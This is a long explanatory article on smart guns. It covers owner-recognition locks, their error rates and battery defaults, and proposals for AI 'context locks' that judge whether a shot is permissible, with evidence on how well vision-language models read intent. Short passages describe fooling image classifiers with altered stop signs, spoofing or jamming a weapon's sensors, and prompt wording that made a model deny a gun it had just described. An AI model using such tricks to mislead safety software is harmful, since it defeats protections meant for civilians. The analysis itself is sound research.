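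A lock like this needs no AI, because the code either matches or doesn't, like a typed password. Several later designs put a radio-frequency identification (RFID) chip in a ring. The chip needs no battery, since the gun's own radio signal powers it at very short range. But the gun identifies only the ring, so anybody wearing it can fire. The iP1, a .22 pistol from the German company Armatix, unlocks when a companion watch is nearby. In 2014 New Jersey's attorney general declined to class it as a personalised handgun because anyone could fire it within ten inches of the watch.

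Fingerprints and faces are harder to check because no two readings of the same finger or face are identical. The software therefore calculates a score *s* for how closely a new reading resembles a stored one, and unlocks the gun if *s* ≥ *τ*, where *τ* is a threshold that the designer sets. Raising *τ* makes the gun less likely to unlock for the wrong user but more likely to stay locked for the right one. Developers balanced these two errors differently, according to the figures they gave Greene.

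| Developer | What the gun checks | False locks (owner refused) | Missed locks (stranger accepted) | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FN Manufacturing | RFID ring | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20 | Goal |
| University of Twente | Grip pressure at one moment | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | Goal, not reached |
| Safe Gun Technology | Fingerprint | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Goal |
| New Jersey Institute of Technology | Grip pressure over time | About 3 in 100 | 2 in 100 | Developer's own result with few people |

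The Twente researchers recorded police officers' grips, and Safe Gun Technology was designing mainly for the police, but their goals were almost opposite. The Twente researchers would have let one stranger in ten fire so that the gun almost never refused an officer, while Safe Gun Technology would have let the gun refuse an officer once in a hundred attempts in order to stop practically every stranger.

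A second sensor can reduce false locks. Biofire's pistol has a fingerprint reader on the grip and a 3D face sensor at the back, and either can unlock it. If each sensor fails to recognise the owner once in 50 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 2,500. But a stranger has two chances of a false match, so the missed-lock rate rises to roughly the sum of the two sensors' rates. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a struggle that smears the grip with blood may turn the owner's face away from the gun as well.

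The number of enrolled users matters for the same reason. The LNK9, a 9mm pistol from Lodestar Technology of Tennessee, stores up to 50 fingerprints. If a stranger's finger has a probability *m* of matching any one stored print by mistake, the probability that it matches at least one of *n* prints is

1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*,

which is close to *nm* when *m* is small. A pistol with 50 prints in its memory would therefore have about 25 times the missed-lock rate of the same pistol with two. This need not be alarming: if *m* were 1 in 100,000, the full list would still let in only about one stranger in 2,000.

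### Blocking the shot, and for how long

Once the software has reached a result, a physical part must allow or prevent firing. Colt used a motor to move a bar into or out of the trigger's path. FN's pistol used a piezoelectric part, which moves when a voltage is applied, to disconnect the trigger, so that an unauthorised user could pull it all the way back without firing. Such parts must also survive recoil. Colt had not hardened some of the load-bearing parts in its two prototypes, and test firing damaged one of them beyond repair.

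An electronic firing system needs no separate block. The trigger pull is an input to a circuit, which sends the firing signal only if it has recognised the user. The Australian company Metal Storm built a working electronically fired pistol about two decades before Biofire launched its "fire-by-wire" pistol, and Smith & Wesson had reportedly tested more than 60,000 rounds of electronically activated ammunition by 2005. Biofire's launch material, carried by the news site Nordot, describes its pistol as the first handgun in the world to work this way, which can be true only of guns on sale.

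The designer must also decide when the gun should lock again, which largely determines whether it protects an officer in a struggle. The M-2000, a shotgun that iGun Technology developed in 1998, works only while the user's ring is within two inches of a reader in the stock, and locks as soon as the ring moves away. The iP1 has a range of 15 inches, according to Greene, and a code typed into the watch keeps it active for one to eight hours. An attacker who seized the iP1 at close quarters could still be within range of the owner's watch.

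Fingerprint guns tend to check once and then stay unlocked while a hand keeps pressure on the grip, so the owner doesn't have to scan again in the middle of a fight. Safe Gun Technology's shotgun relocks after the grip has been released for more than one second. FN also allowed one second, so that a user could change hands without a new check. Anyone who pulled the gun away and gripped it within that second would presumably be able to fire it.

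### What should happen when the battery dies?

A gun whose electronics have failed can't identify its user, so the designer has to choose in advance whether it will then lock or unlock for everyone. If it fails locked, it protects children, bystanders and an officer whose pistol has been taken, but leaves an owner under attack without a weapon. If it fails unlocked, the owner can still fire it, but so can anyone else who gets hold of it.

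Suppose the electronics are dead a fraction *d* of the time. In a year, the owner urgently needs to fire *N* times on average, and somebody else tries to fire the gun *U* times. A gun that fails locked will not fire when its owner needs it about *dN* times a year, and one that fails unlocked will fire for the wrong person about *dU* times. Because *d* appears in both, a better battery makes either failure rarer without changing which default is safer. The safer default depends on how *N* compares with *U* and how bad each outcome would be. Parents of a toddler who live on a quiet street have good reason to want a gun that fails locked. A police officer may need to fire more often than most parents, but also runs a greater risk of losing the gun in a struggle.

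Most developers designed their guns to stay locked if the system fails. Kodiak Industries of Utah did this with the Intelligun, a fingerprint lock for an existing type of .45 pistol, but also supplied a key that makes the gun work with a flat battery. Safe Gun Technology's shotgun stayed locked too, but the owner could attach an ordinary 9-volt battery to a contact on the gun and try again. The Irish company TriggerSmart made locking the default but could set a customer's gun to unlock instead.

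FN's pistol, by contrast, stayed ready to fire after an authorised user let go, which saved the power needed to lock it. The electronics ran a new check the next time somebody gripped it. If the battery died before then, the gun would presumably stay in its last state, which would be unlocked if its owner had been the last to use it.

Biofire's founder and chief executive, Kai Kloepfer, describes a smart gun as "always locked by default" in WHYY's *The first smart gun with facial and fingerprint recognition is now for sale*. A dead battery can't really leave an electronically fired gun unlocked, since firing also needs power. Biofire says one charge lasts several months with average use. Lodestar, however, recommends charging its LNK9 every day, or switching on a "deep sleep" mode that extends the battery life to five days, according to the Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Status of Personalized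 Handgun Technology* (2026). A household that keeps a pistol for an emergency that may never come is likely to stop charging it that often.

### Makers' figures and outside tests

More than 300 police respondents listed their concerns about smart guns in a Sandia survey in the 1990s, and they mentioned reliability almost three times as often as anything else. Greene found in 2013 that nobody had published data on the overall reliability of these guns. Kodiak expected fewer than one failure in 10,000 from its Intelligun, but gave that figure around the time it was planning its first trials with users. iGun reported that its shotgun had passed a 3,000-round test and that its only failure came when mud jammed the ordinary mechanism. TriggerSmart said it had fired its guns more than 1,000 times, with no outside test.

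FN documented its trial best. Its testers fired 1,500 rounds from three pistols and ran 150 checks of the recognition system, which made no errors. But after 600 rounds, the first pistol began to fire for an unauthorised user because a loose screw had lodged in the locking mechanism. The testers fixed the screws and had no further trouble. A gun can therefore fail to lock even when its recognition software works perfectly.

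A run of 150 checks is also too short to support FN's goal of refusing an authorised user no more than once in 2,000 attempts. Even if every check involved an authorised user, a system that failed one time in 50 would have about a 5% chance of completing all 150 without a failure. FN would have needed about 6,000 consecutive checks without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 2,000 with the usual 95% confidence, and Kodiak would need about 30,000 to support its claim.

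Outsiders tested the iP1, with conflicting results. Visitors working for the National Institute of Justice fired ten rounds without a malfunction, and testers at a Maryland police laboratory got through 20 after some initial difficulty synchronising the gun with the watch. An American test laboratory reported that three iP1s met California's requirements, which include firing 600 rounds with no more than six malfunctions. But in 2014, reviewers for *America's 1st Freedom*, a magazine of the National Rifle Association (NRA), found that their iP1 took 12 seconds to start up and never got through a full ten-round magazine. The NRA opposes laws that would require smart guns, and Armatix had an incentive to submit good specimens for approval, so neither set of results establishes how the gun would have performed for ordinary buyers.

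There is less evidence on Biofire's pistol. In April 2023, a prototype twice failed to fire during a demonstration for Reuters, according to Dawn's *Smart gun operating on facial recognition goes on sale in US*. Kloepfer blamed pre-production mechanical parts and said the company had fully tested the software and electronics. In another demonstration, for NPR at Biofire's own range, the pistol fired for Kloepfer and stayed locked for a reporter. As of July 2023, the company had not published failure rates, but Kloepfer promised to give them to customers before taking non-refundable final payments, according to Biometric Update's *Biofire will avoid triggering regulation as biometric smart gun reaches pre orders*.

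California has since certified the pistol for sale. If the state still uses the firing test that the iP1 took, the pistol has had some independent testing, but a gun could malfunction once in every hundred rounds and still pass. Such a test also shows little about whether a frightened owner with wet hands can unlock the gun.

In July 2026, the Maryland Handgun Roster Board knew of no public study or evaluation of such guns since Greene's. It concluded that none of the guns had yet proved "broadly reliable". The board relied on public documents and commissioned no tests, so its conclusion reflects missing evidence more than known defects. Buyers still have no independent failure rate to consult. New Jersey's approval process may eventually produce one, because state law, as reprinted in Justia's *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2023), requires testing by an accredited independent laboratory.

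### What has reached buyers

Reports disagree about when Biofire's pistol became available, mostly because they describe different events. The Star's *Smart gun operating on facial recognition goes on sale in US* appeared in April 2023, when the company was only taking pre-orders and hoped to ship as early as the end of that year. In March 2024, Biometric Update's *US first biometric gun to reach buyers this month* reported that a first batch would go to investors, friends and company connections. Shooting News Weekly's *A Milestone Passed* reported that the August 2024 announcement concerned customers who had pre-ordered.

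August 2024 is therefore the best estimate for when ordinary deliveries began, though it relies on the company's own statement. Biofire said in early 2024 that it had thousands of customers, without giving an exact number, and it had disclosed no sales figures by July 2026. The pistol starts at $1,499.

Lodestar launched the LNK9 pistol in March 2026 at $979.99, according to Biometric Update's *Lodestar launches biometric 9mm handgun into skeptical market*. By July, the Maryland board had found it on Lodestar's website for $994.99. The pistol has a fingerprint reader in the grip, a PIN pad, and a Bluetooth link that the owner uses to manage the gun. Lodestar says that the fingerprints stay on the gun and that unlocking doesn't depend on a remote server. The board lists the pistol as available for sale, but Lodestar hasn't disclosed how many it has sold.

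The board counts a third gun, the Sentry, which Free State Firearms of Kansas sells through a few dealers for $1,895 to $3,495. It unlocks for an RFID ring and uses no biometrics. The company says a sheriff's office in Real County, Texas, uses it when transporting prisoners. An officer who mainly worries about a prisoner grabbing the gun, and who may have to draw it with gloves on, has less need for a lock that recognises a particular person.

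Sources disagree more sharply about the iP1. WHYY reports that Armatix brought it to market in 2014, but the Maryland board believes that the company never sold it in the United States. Both may be partly right, because at least one American shop offered the gun that year and then backed out under pressure from gun-rights activists. Armatix told Greene that it had sold the gun in Europe and Asia.

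### Which deaths could such a lock prevent?

A self-locking gun would most clearly help when a child finds a loaded pistol. In 2022, children in the United States unintentionally shot someone more than 320 times, killing 145 people, Nick Suplina of the gun-control group Everytown told NPR. Smoking Gun counted at least 156 such shootings and 56 deaths in 2024 by early August. A perfect lock on every gun would have prevented nearly all of the 145 deaths in 2022. If only one in a hundred of the guns involved had such a lock, it would have prevented one or two.

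The owner's habits could cancel some of that benefit. The Maryland board worries that buyers will trust the lock and stop putting the gun away, and it notes that Biofire's marketing shows the pistol stored openly in a living room. Suppose a child has a 2% chance of getting into the gun safe. Moving the pistol to an open shelf makes the child safer only if the gun's own lock would fail for that child less than 2% of the time. Almost any lock would be an improvement for a family that now keeps a loaded gun in an unlocked drawer.

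The best count of police officers killed with police weapons is old, covering 1979 to 1992. In that period, attackers killed 182 officers with the officers' own or a colleague's service weapon, according to Federal Bureau of Investigation figures cited by Sandia. That was about 13 deaths a year and 16% of all officers killed. A lock could have saved an officer only if the gun had relocked before the attacker tried to fire it, so when the gun relocks matters as much here as how accurate its sensor is.

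Americans lose hundreds of thousands of guns a year to theft or carelessness, and a lock could make some of them useless to whoever ends up with them. Saving lives this way is much harder, because a criminal who steals a locked pistol can often get one without a lock instead.

Locks that recognise the owner would not prevent most gun suicides, and suicides made up 54% of US gun deaths in 2021. A lock might stop a teenager who takes a parent's pistol, but it will unlock for an owner who wants to die. Eileen McCarron, president of the campaign group Colorado Ceasefire, made this objection to Biofire's gun. A lock also would not stop an owner who murders a spouse or opens fire on a crowd. Kloepfer began working on smart guns after a gunman killed 12 people at a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in 2012, and he accepts that his pistol would not have prevented that attack.

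### Would gun owners buy one?

A personalised gun can save lives only if people buy it. In a 2019 online survey by Johns Hopkins University researchers, 79% of current American gun owners thought licensed dealers should offer both ordinary and personalised guns, but only 18% said they were likely to buy a personalised one once they took the extra cost into account. About 70% were very or somewhat concerned about whether it would work when needed, and more than half worried about the price.

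Even 18% may be too high. NSSF (2019), the American gun industry's trade association, pointed out that the study's researchers had described the prices in their questions as "substantially lower than the current expected cost". The association has an interest in playing down demand, but the researchers themselves wrote that the low prices were likely to make the guns look more desirable than they were.

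An earlier Johns Hopkins survey had more favorable results. The Trace (2016), a news site that covers gun violence, reported that 59% of 3,949 respondents would consider a "childproof" gun if they were buying a new handgun, as would 43% of those who already owned a gun. The 2019 result is the better guide to sales, because people who would consider a gun may not buy it, and the word "childproof" describes a benefit but not the risk that the gun might fail.

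The Trace's *Gun owners support smart guns but few would buy them* reported that owners who already stored their guns safely were 50% more likely to buy a personalised one. The first buyers would tend to be people whose children were already at lower risk, so an estimate that split the national count of child shootings by market share would overstate the lives saved. Cassandra Crifasi, a co-author of the 2019 study who now also sits on the Maryland board, told The Trace that replacing every existing gun would bring public health benefits, but that personalised guns would take "a huge amount of time" to spread through the market. The American market gained more than eight million new handguns in 2023, almost all of which will fire for anyone who picks them up.

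## Can a gun judge whether a shot is permissible?

An authorised-user lock lets the owner shoot anyone. To stop an owner who means to commit murder, a gun would need a context lock, which checks the circumstances of the shot. Geofenced guns, which work only in certain places, got as far as a demonstration model. Locks that assess the holder's reasons exist only as computer simulations.

The designs differ mainly in how much their software must determine. A gun can find its position with a radio receiver, and a camera can often distinguish a deer from a person. But whether a killing is justified depends on what several people know, want and are about to do. Recent tests give little reason to trust software to infer this from a camera and a microphone.

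### Guns that work only in certain places

John Martin invented the first geofenced gun in 1984, and a demonstration model with a timer and movement sensors appeared in 1989. One of his designs needs no map or radio. The gun must lie still for a long period, such as 24 hours, before it will fire. Once picked up, it works for perhaps five minutes, then locks until it has lain still for that long again. The owner can use it against a burglar, but a robber who carries it across town will probably arrive with a locked gun. Because the design limits time instead of distance, a robber driving at 60 km/h could travel five kilometres in those five minutes.

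Other designs use radio. In some, the gun can fire only while it receives a signal from a fixed transmitter, whose range sets the permitted area. In others, the gun calculates its position from satellites or phone masts and compares it with a stored area, such as a house, a shop or a hunting ground.

None of these guns takes the target into account, so a husband could still shoot his wife at home. A geofence could prevent a robbery, a drive-by shooting or a massacre away from the owner's property, but it would also disable a pistol carried for protection in the street.

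A designer can list either the places where the gun works or the places where it doesn't. Janoowalla, in *Shadow of the smart machine*, a blog post for the British innovation foundation Nesta, imagines a gun that will not fire in a school or a densely populated urban area. An outdated list of forbidden places would let the gun fire in a new school, while an outdated list of permitted places would stop it from firing in its owner's new house. Position signals also fail indoors, as the soldiers at Fort Benning found with Safe Shoot in concrete buildings, and a school shooting may well happen in such a building. To be safe, a gun with a list of forbidden places would have to lock whenever it lost its position signal, which would disable it in many lawful places.

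Nobody has developed geofenced guns commercially. An important reason is that they would do little about crime unless legislators also restricted ordinary guns.

### Al-Ali's limited-target firearms

Al-Ali uses the term "limited-target firearms" for guns that would not fire at blatantly illegal targets. He proposed them in Verfassungsblog in March 2026, after a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. He gives school shootings and the mass killing of civilians in war as examples of what they might prevent.

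This narrow aim is more practical because the software would not have to settle doubtful cases. In peacetime, though, nearly everyone an owner could lawfully shoot in self-defence is a civilian, so a lock that protected all civilians would prevent nearly all self-defence. A lock on a privately owned gun would have to either protect a much smaller group, such as small children, or take into account what the person in the sights is doing. Al-Ali does not say which he prefers.

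He argues that the technology already exists, because precision-guided firearms and military fire-control systems can follow a target and distinguish it from its surroundings. In a sight such as the SMASH, however, the holder chooses the target first. Following an object that a person has marked is much easier than determining that the object is a child who must not be shot. Those sights show that a gun can carry the necessary camera and computer, but they don't solve the recognition problem.

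Al-Ali answers an objection about human agency. Many American gun owners fear that any limit on firing will lead towards control of the population, and other critics worry about "moral deskilling", in which people who rely on machines lose the ability to make ethical decisions. He replies that the law already removes some choices. New Jersey generally limits civilian magazines to ten rounds, and medical regulators require fittings that physically prevent anyone from connecting the wrong gas to a patient's oxygen supply. Since targeting civilians is plainly wrong, he thinks the person holding a gun loses nothing of value when the gun prevents it.

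That reply works for a lock that makes no mistakes. Gas fittings and magazine limits don't have to recognise anything; a fitting's shape blocks the wrong connection in any light. The holder of a limited-target firearm would lose the freedom to take illegal shots and also some lawful ones. How many lawful shots it blocks would depend on the camera and the software.

Critics also say that attackers would switch to another weapon, which criminologists call displacement. Al-Ali responds that a policy should be judged by the total harm it prevents. Steering-wheel locks, for example, are worth fitting even though a determined thief can tow the car. He adds that many unlawful shootings come from panic, fatigue or poor training. A frightened soldier might fire at a shadow, but if his rifle locks because the shadow is a child, he is very unlikely to draw a pistol and kill the child deliberately.

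The soldier is a convincing example, and the householder who mistakes her brother for a burglar is a similar one. But someone planning a school shooting can choose an ordinary gun weeks ahead. According to Al-Ali, the Tumbler Ridge attacker had used ChatGPT while planning. That attack prompted his article, but his reply on displacement covers it poorly.

When he discusses the guns' errors, he asks only whether the guns would reduce harm overall. Elsewhere he claims that a physical block "entirely eliminates" accidental and negligent harm, which cannot be true of a lock that makes mistakes. His proposed policy is more cautious. Governments would begin with research funding, purchasing preferences, supervised trials and liability rules. They would require the technology in new guns only after evidence showed that it was effective and reliable.

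### Weapons that refuse an order

Armies have an easier version of the recognition problem, because the law of war gives some protected people and places visible markings. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose "minimally-just" weapons that use these markings. Humans choose the target, and the weapon calls off the attack if its sensors unexpectedly detect something protected in the target area. Reasons to call off the attack include symbols such as the Red Cross, the stored locations of hospitals, schools and religious sites, signals of surrender, and people who are out of the fight because of wounds or capture.

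The case for such refusals is that a sound order can become wrong before the weapon arrives. Galliott and Scholz mention a guided bomb that strikes a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it, and a missile that hits a Red Cross facility. A weapon that turned away would not carry out the order, but most commanders would have cancelled the strike themselves if they had seen the sensor data.

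The design would not stop a commander who wants to destroy a hospital. The weapon responds only to protected objects that the humans who chose the target did not expect. If they have already recorded the hospital and approved the strike, the weapon proceeds. The design also keeps a log for later review, which might deter such a commander.

The main military argument against these weapons is that an enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is already a war crime, and that planners could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross and then program the weapon to expect the false symbol. But if the enemy puts up the symbol after planning has finished, the weapon will still abort. The attacking side would lose that strike but could try again after checking the site, which may be acceptable unless the target is about to fire.

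An enemy might also alter an object so that software misreads it while people notice nothing. In one experiment, researchers added marks resembling wear and tear to stop signs, and an image classifier labelled every one as a speed-limit sign. Another team found that standard detectors, which must first locate the sign in a scene, still identified the altered signs correctly every time. Galliott and Scholz conclude that a trick that works at every angle, range and light level is hard to imagine, though they call for more research. They want the code and training images published so that everyone can test them, but publication would also let an enemy practise fooling the software.

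Their answer on sabotage is less persuasive. They write that a humanitarian site would not disable the weapon's sensor in self-defence, so if an enemy does this, the protective function is not needed. But an air-defence unit beside a hospital could jam the sensor, and the hospital would then lose its protection.

A rifle that refuses to fire could endanger the soldier holding it. Janoowalla worries that an enemy who gained control of an army's intelligent guns could leave its soldiers unable to fire back. Even if no one attacks the software, soldiers may trust it too much. *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (Galliott and Scholz, 2020) lists complacency and the transfer of responsibility among the possible consequences of its proposal.

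An AI system can recognise protected targets without locking the weapon. Athena AI, an Australian system, identifies people and objects that must not be targeted and leaves the decision to its operators, according to *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022). An enemy who imitated a protected symbol could mislead the operators, but they would still be able to fire.

### Arkin's ethical governor

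The American roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" that permits or suppresses an autonomous robot's decision to use lethal force before it reaches the weapon. Galliott and Scholz consider it the most advanced prototype of a "maximally-just" system, which also reasons about which attacks are permitted or required.

The robot's sensors assign each possible target a class, such as combatant, and a certainty *λ*. The governor permits an attack only if

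- *λ* reaches a threshold *τ* set before the mission;
- no active prohibition applies, such as the ban on attacking hospitals;
- at least one active obligation applies, such as an order to engage enemy convoys; and
- the expected damage to civilians and buildings is acceptable, given the military importance of the target.

Arkin and two colleagues tested a prototype on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The soldiers were a legitimate class of target, but the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor suppressed the attack. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor searched for a weapon and an aiming point that would spare both buildings, and permitted a bomb that might still kill the people in the taxi.

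A minimally-just weapon makes no such trade-off. If the software cannot tell what is in the target area, a minimally-just weapon attacks as ordered, while a robot with a governor holds its fire because *λ* is too low. Recognition failures therefore cause missed locks in the minimally-just weapon and false locks in the robot with a governor. An army that worries most about civilian deaths has a reason to prefer the robot with a governor, despite its greater complexity, provided that its certainty figures are accurate.

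The prototype assumed that people would be identified correctly. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that the governor's rules can help only if it has first classified people correctly. A soldier who has lost his weapon may need protection as a prisoner, and a civilian who joins the fighting may become a lawful target. Arkin concedes that even humans find it hard to tell whether a target is legitimate in the confusion of war, but he expects future robots to do better. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) points out that even accurate recognition might not be enough, because the law of war may require human judgement that a maximally just machine cannot supply.

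Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Defense Department intended to use his system. Researchers have continued this work. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) describes a "consequence engine" that simulates the outcome of each possible action before choosing which to allow. It also describes newer governors that combine learned risk estimates with explicit rules.

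### A computer proof that a gun must lock

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York, make the most ambitious proposal for an ordinary gun. In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, they want guns whose software works out whether a shot would be ethical. They imagine a man driving to a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, with an assault rifle, as an attacker did in 2019. While he is in the car park, the AI rules out self-defence and locks his rifle. If he attacks people with a knife instead, the police officers' guns stay unlocked, because shooting him would save innocent people.

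To distinguish the two shots, they use the Doctrine of Double Effect, a traditional principle about actions that have both good and bad results. In their version, an action is permissible if it meets all of these conditions:

- C1: The action is not forbidden in itself.
- C2: Its good effects outweigh its bad ones by more than a set amount *γ*, which is greater than zero.
- C3a: The person acting intends only the good effects.
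- C3b: The person intends none of the bad effects.
- C4: The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
- C5: If there are bad effects, the person would prefer a situation in which the action was unnecessary.

A computer also needs a precise reason why killing is wrong. Bringsjord and colleagues say that killing prevents a person from achieving any future goal. By their definition, *x* uses action *a* to prevent *y* from achieving goal *g* when four conditions hold: *x* knows that *y* wants *g* and intends to achieve it; *x* knows that *y* plans something that will succeed unless *x* interferes; *x* knows that *a* will block the goal; and *x* does *a*.

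The first simulation concerns an attacker's shot at an innocent person. A theorem prover called ShadowProver starts from formulas describing what the attacker and victim know and intend, and derives that the shot would prevent the victim from achieving any goal. A rule forbids this unless the Doctrine of Double Effect makes an exception. ShadowProver can't prove an exception, so the gun must lock. The prover reached this conclusion in less than a second on an Apple laptop.

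In the second simulation, a shot kills the attacker and saves four police officers. It also prevents a person from achieving his goals, so the same prohibition applies, but this time the prover can show that the doctrine permits the shot. The proof that the gun must not lock took 3 seconds. Kogler's soldiers took about that long to see a target, identify it and fire, so an officer could die before the proof was complete. But the researchers had not optimised the program, and faster hardware would presumably shorten the delay.

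The doctrine causes more problems in cases beyond the paper's example. Suppose every life has the same value *v*. Killing one attacker to save four officers gains 3*v*, which can easily exceed *γ*. Killing one attacker to save one victim gains nothing, so C2 fails and the gun locks. The gun would also lock for a woman who had to kill two attackers to save herself, because the result is a net loss of *v*. A designer could fix this by giving an attacker's life less weight, but that is a contested moral decision, and the paper doesn't specify the values.

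C4 is also awkward, because the police shot saves people by stopping the attacker, which usually means wounding or killing him. The shot satisfies C4 only if the software treats stopping him as the means and his death as a side effect. An officer who wants to stop an attacker may pull the trigger in the same way as one who wants to kill him. The researchers found C5 very difficult to express formally and left it for future work.

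### What the proof takes for granted

The simulations tested reasoning and used no camera or microphone. The prover received formulas stating what people knew and intended, and showed what followed from them. Bringsjord and colleagues say a gun-guarding AI would need to be able to learn the holder's intentions, but they don't show how it could.

Publicity for the paper blurred this difference. Newswise, which distributes press material, reported that the technology could "perceive" a person's intent and environment in 2.3 seconds. It also quoted Bringsjord's hope that some police officers could eventually be replaced by machines that "as a matter of ironclad logic, cannot do wrong". Logic guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises, so software that misclassifies a frightened shopkeeper as a robber can lock his gun without making a logical error.

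Missing information would especially hurt legitimate users. Once the prover has established that a shot would kill someone, the gun locks unless the prover can also establish an exception. A person defending herself therefore can't fire if the prover lacks the information to show that an exception applies.

The table compares what the various proposals require.

| Proposal | What the machine must recognise | What happens if it can't tell | Furthest stage reached |
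|---|---|---|---|
| Geofenced gun | Its position, or how long ago somebody picked it up | Depends on the design | Demonstration model |
| Limited-target firearm | People who are blatantly illegal targets | Presumably fires | Proposal |
| Minimally-just weapon | Protected symbols, places and signs of surrender | Attacks as ordered | Proposal |
| Ethical governor | Combatants, protected sites and likely damage | Holds fire | Simulation |
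| Double-effect lock | What people know and intend, and what the shot would do | Locks if the shot would kill and it can't prove an exception | Simulation |

### Ordinary guns, hackers and armed citizens

Bringsjord and colleagues answer two practical objections. The first is that attackers would use guns without the AI, as in the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris, which used rifles from Slovakia. They reply that the guarding AI need not be inside the gun. The attackers had to travel to the magazine's office, and AI connected to sensors across the city could have detected their weapons and obstructed them on the way.

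In *Quote of the day*, a post on his gun blog, Huffman doubts that sensors could reliably find one rifle, given how many drugs get past vehicle searches. He adds that if a city's AI can stop an attacker who has an ordinary gun, nobody needs a second AI in the gun. That doesn't quite follow, since two imperfect barriers may stop more attacks than one. Still, his point shows that the reply changes the proposal from a lock on one person's gun to surveillance of everybody in the city.

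The other objection is that hackers would remove the AI. Bringsjord and colleagues suggest building the ethical rules into hardware that nobody can alter, though they admit that the problem needs longer discussion. Huffman compares this to putting an unalterable ethical AI on a knife. The comparison suits a mechanical gun better than an electronically fired one, which already needs a circuit to fire. Unalterable hardware would also prevent the maker from correcting a mistaken rule after selling the gun. It would protect only the rules, so false sensor readings could still lead to a wrong result.

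*Researchers Want To Equip Smart Guns With "Ethical AI"*, an article on the gun-rights news site Bearing Arms, points out that Americans already own about 400 million guns without the AI. It also criticises the paper for dividing armed people into criminals and police. An ordinary citizen might draw a pistol to stop a gunman who is aiming at someone in a car park. The pistol's camera might not show the gunman at all, so the software would have far less information than the citizen it overruled.

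The site also raises the difficulty of domestic violence. If an abused woman points a gun at her partner, a camera may show her as the only armed person in the room. Recognising that she is defending herself may require knowledge of a threat from ten minutes or ten years earlier. The Next Web's *Researchers propose 'ethically correct AI' for smart guns* (2021) was much more favourable to the idea, but conceded that it takes "a leap of faith" to assume an AI could distinguish a home invasion from domestic violence.

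### How well do current models read threat and intent?

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images or video in ordinary language, have improved greatly since 2021 and are the obvious candidates to supply what Bringsjord's prover lacked. They often do well when the danger is plain. *V-DEAL* (2026) tested whether six models could identify the harmful intent in 300 videos. The models' answers partly or fully matched the reference explanation in 1,619 of 1,800 cases, or 90%. Every video had a harmful intent, so the test didn't measure how often the models would see harm in an innocent scene, which is the error that causes false locks.

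Ordinary intentions are harder to read, even for people. *IntentVLM* (2026) reports that humans answered about 78% of the questions correctly in a video test of everyday intentions. *Human-MME* (2025) lists models that scored between 66.5% and 88.1% on questions about people's intentions in a different, multiple-choice test. A good model may therefore do about as well as a person on such questions. But the models chose from a short list of possible answers, which a gun's camera would not supply.

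The evidence closest to an armed encounter comes from police body cameras. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested four video-analysis systems on 27 British recordings totalling 118 minutes. Three were 2026 models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the fourth combined several models. The systems had to find events such as handcuffing, restraint and Taser use, and identify who was speaking.

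The combined system did best on five of the six measures, but its event score was only 63.1 out of 100 on a scale that penalises both missed and wrongly reported events. The recordings did not support 13.6% of the events it reported, and it attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker. Confusing speakers could be fatal in a context lock, because whether a shot is permissible may depend on whether the holder or the person being aimed at said "I'll kill you".

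The recordings were difficult and showed more severe and high-profile incidents than police officers usually face. Mustafa and Husain did not ask the systems whether anyone should shoot. The systems also analysed finished recordings, taking up to 39 seconds per minute of footage, whereas a gun would have to decide during the event, without footage of what happened next.

Small changes in instructions can also alter what a model reports. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026), a prompt told a model to mention weapons, fire, vehicles or injuries only if it saw them. The model ended 91% of its descriptions by denying that any were visible, sometimes straight after describing a gun. A more neutral prompt reduced the share of descriptions containing a denial to 6%. Definitions mattered too. The researchers' speech software marked 715 lines of dialogue as threatening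 when giving orders counted as a threat, but only 129 when the “threat” category was limited to threats of violence. A lock's maker would have to make similar choices about definitions, which could affect users just as much.

Models also infer threats from evidence that cannot show one. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) showed eight models photographs of faces and asked questions about hiring, law and health, including whether the person seemed threatening. The correct answer was "Cannot tell" when the face could not settle the question. On the legal questions, the models answered correctly 60% of the time on average, and the weakest, Llama-3.2-Vision, did so 7% of the time. The best model scored 93.8% across all three subjects, so developers can clearly train a model to answer "Cannot tell" when it should. But that answer doesn't determine whether a context lock should let the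 gun fire, so the designer has to choose a default.

Doubtful cases are also the most prone to prejudice. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) gave eleven language models written emergency calls that differed in the suspect's race, gender or religious dress. In six scenarios, such as a stabbing in progress, every model gave the call the same high priority whoever the suspect was. All the substantial bias appeared in nine other scenarios, which lacked clear signs of a threat. This supports Al-Ali's decision to address only blatant cases, and counts against any lock that must judge a stranger whose behaviour is unclear.

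### Three hard cases

Suppose a 16-year-old breaks into a house at night and attacks the owner with a knife. A geofenced gun fires because it is at home. If a limited-target firearm locks when aimed at anyone under 18, the owner can't shoot, and better age recognition would only make the gun lock more reliably. If it locks only for small children, the owner can defend himself, but the gun would also fire at teenage pupils in a school. No age limit separates the attacker from the pupils, so the software has to detect what the teenager is doing.

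A model might recognise the knife and the rapid approach, since both are visible. A double-effect lock would still have to weigh one life against another, and the shot would fail C2 unless the attacker's life counts for less. The idea behind minimally-just weapons could help later in the scene. If the boy drops the knife and raises his hands, a lock that recognised surrender could prevent a shot that would no longer be self-defence.

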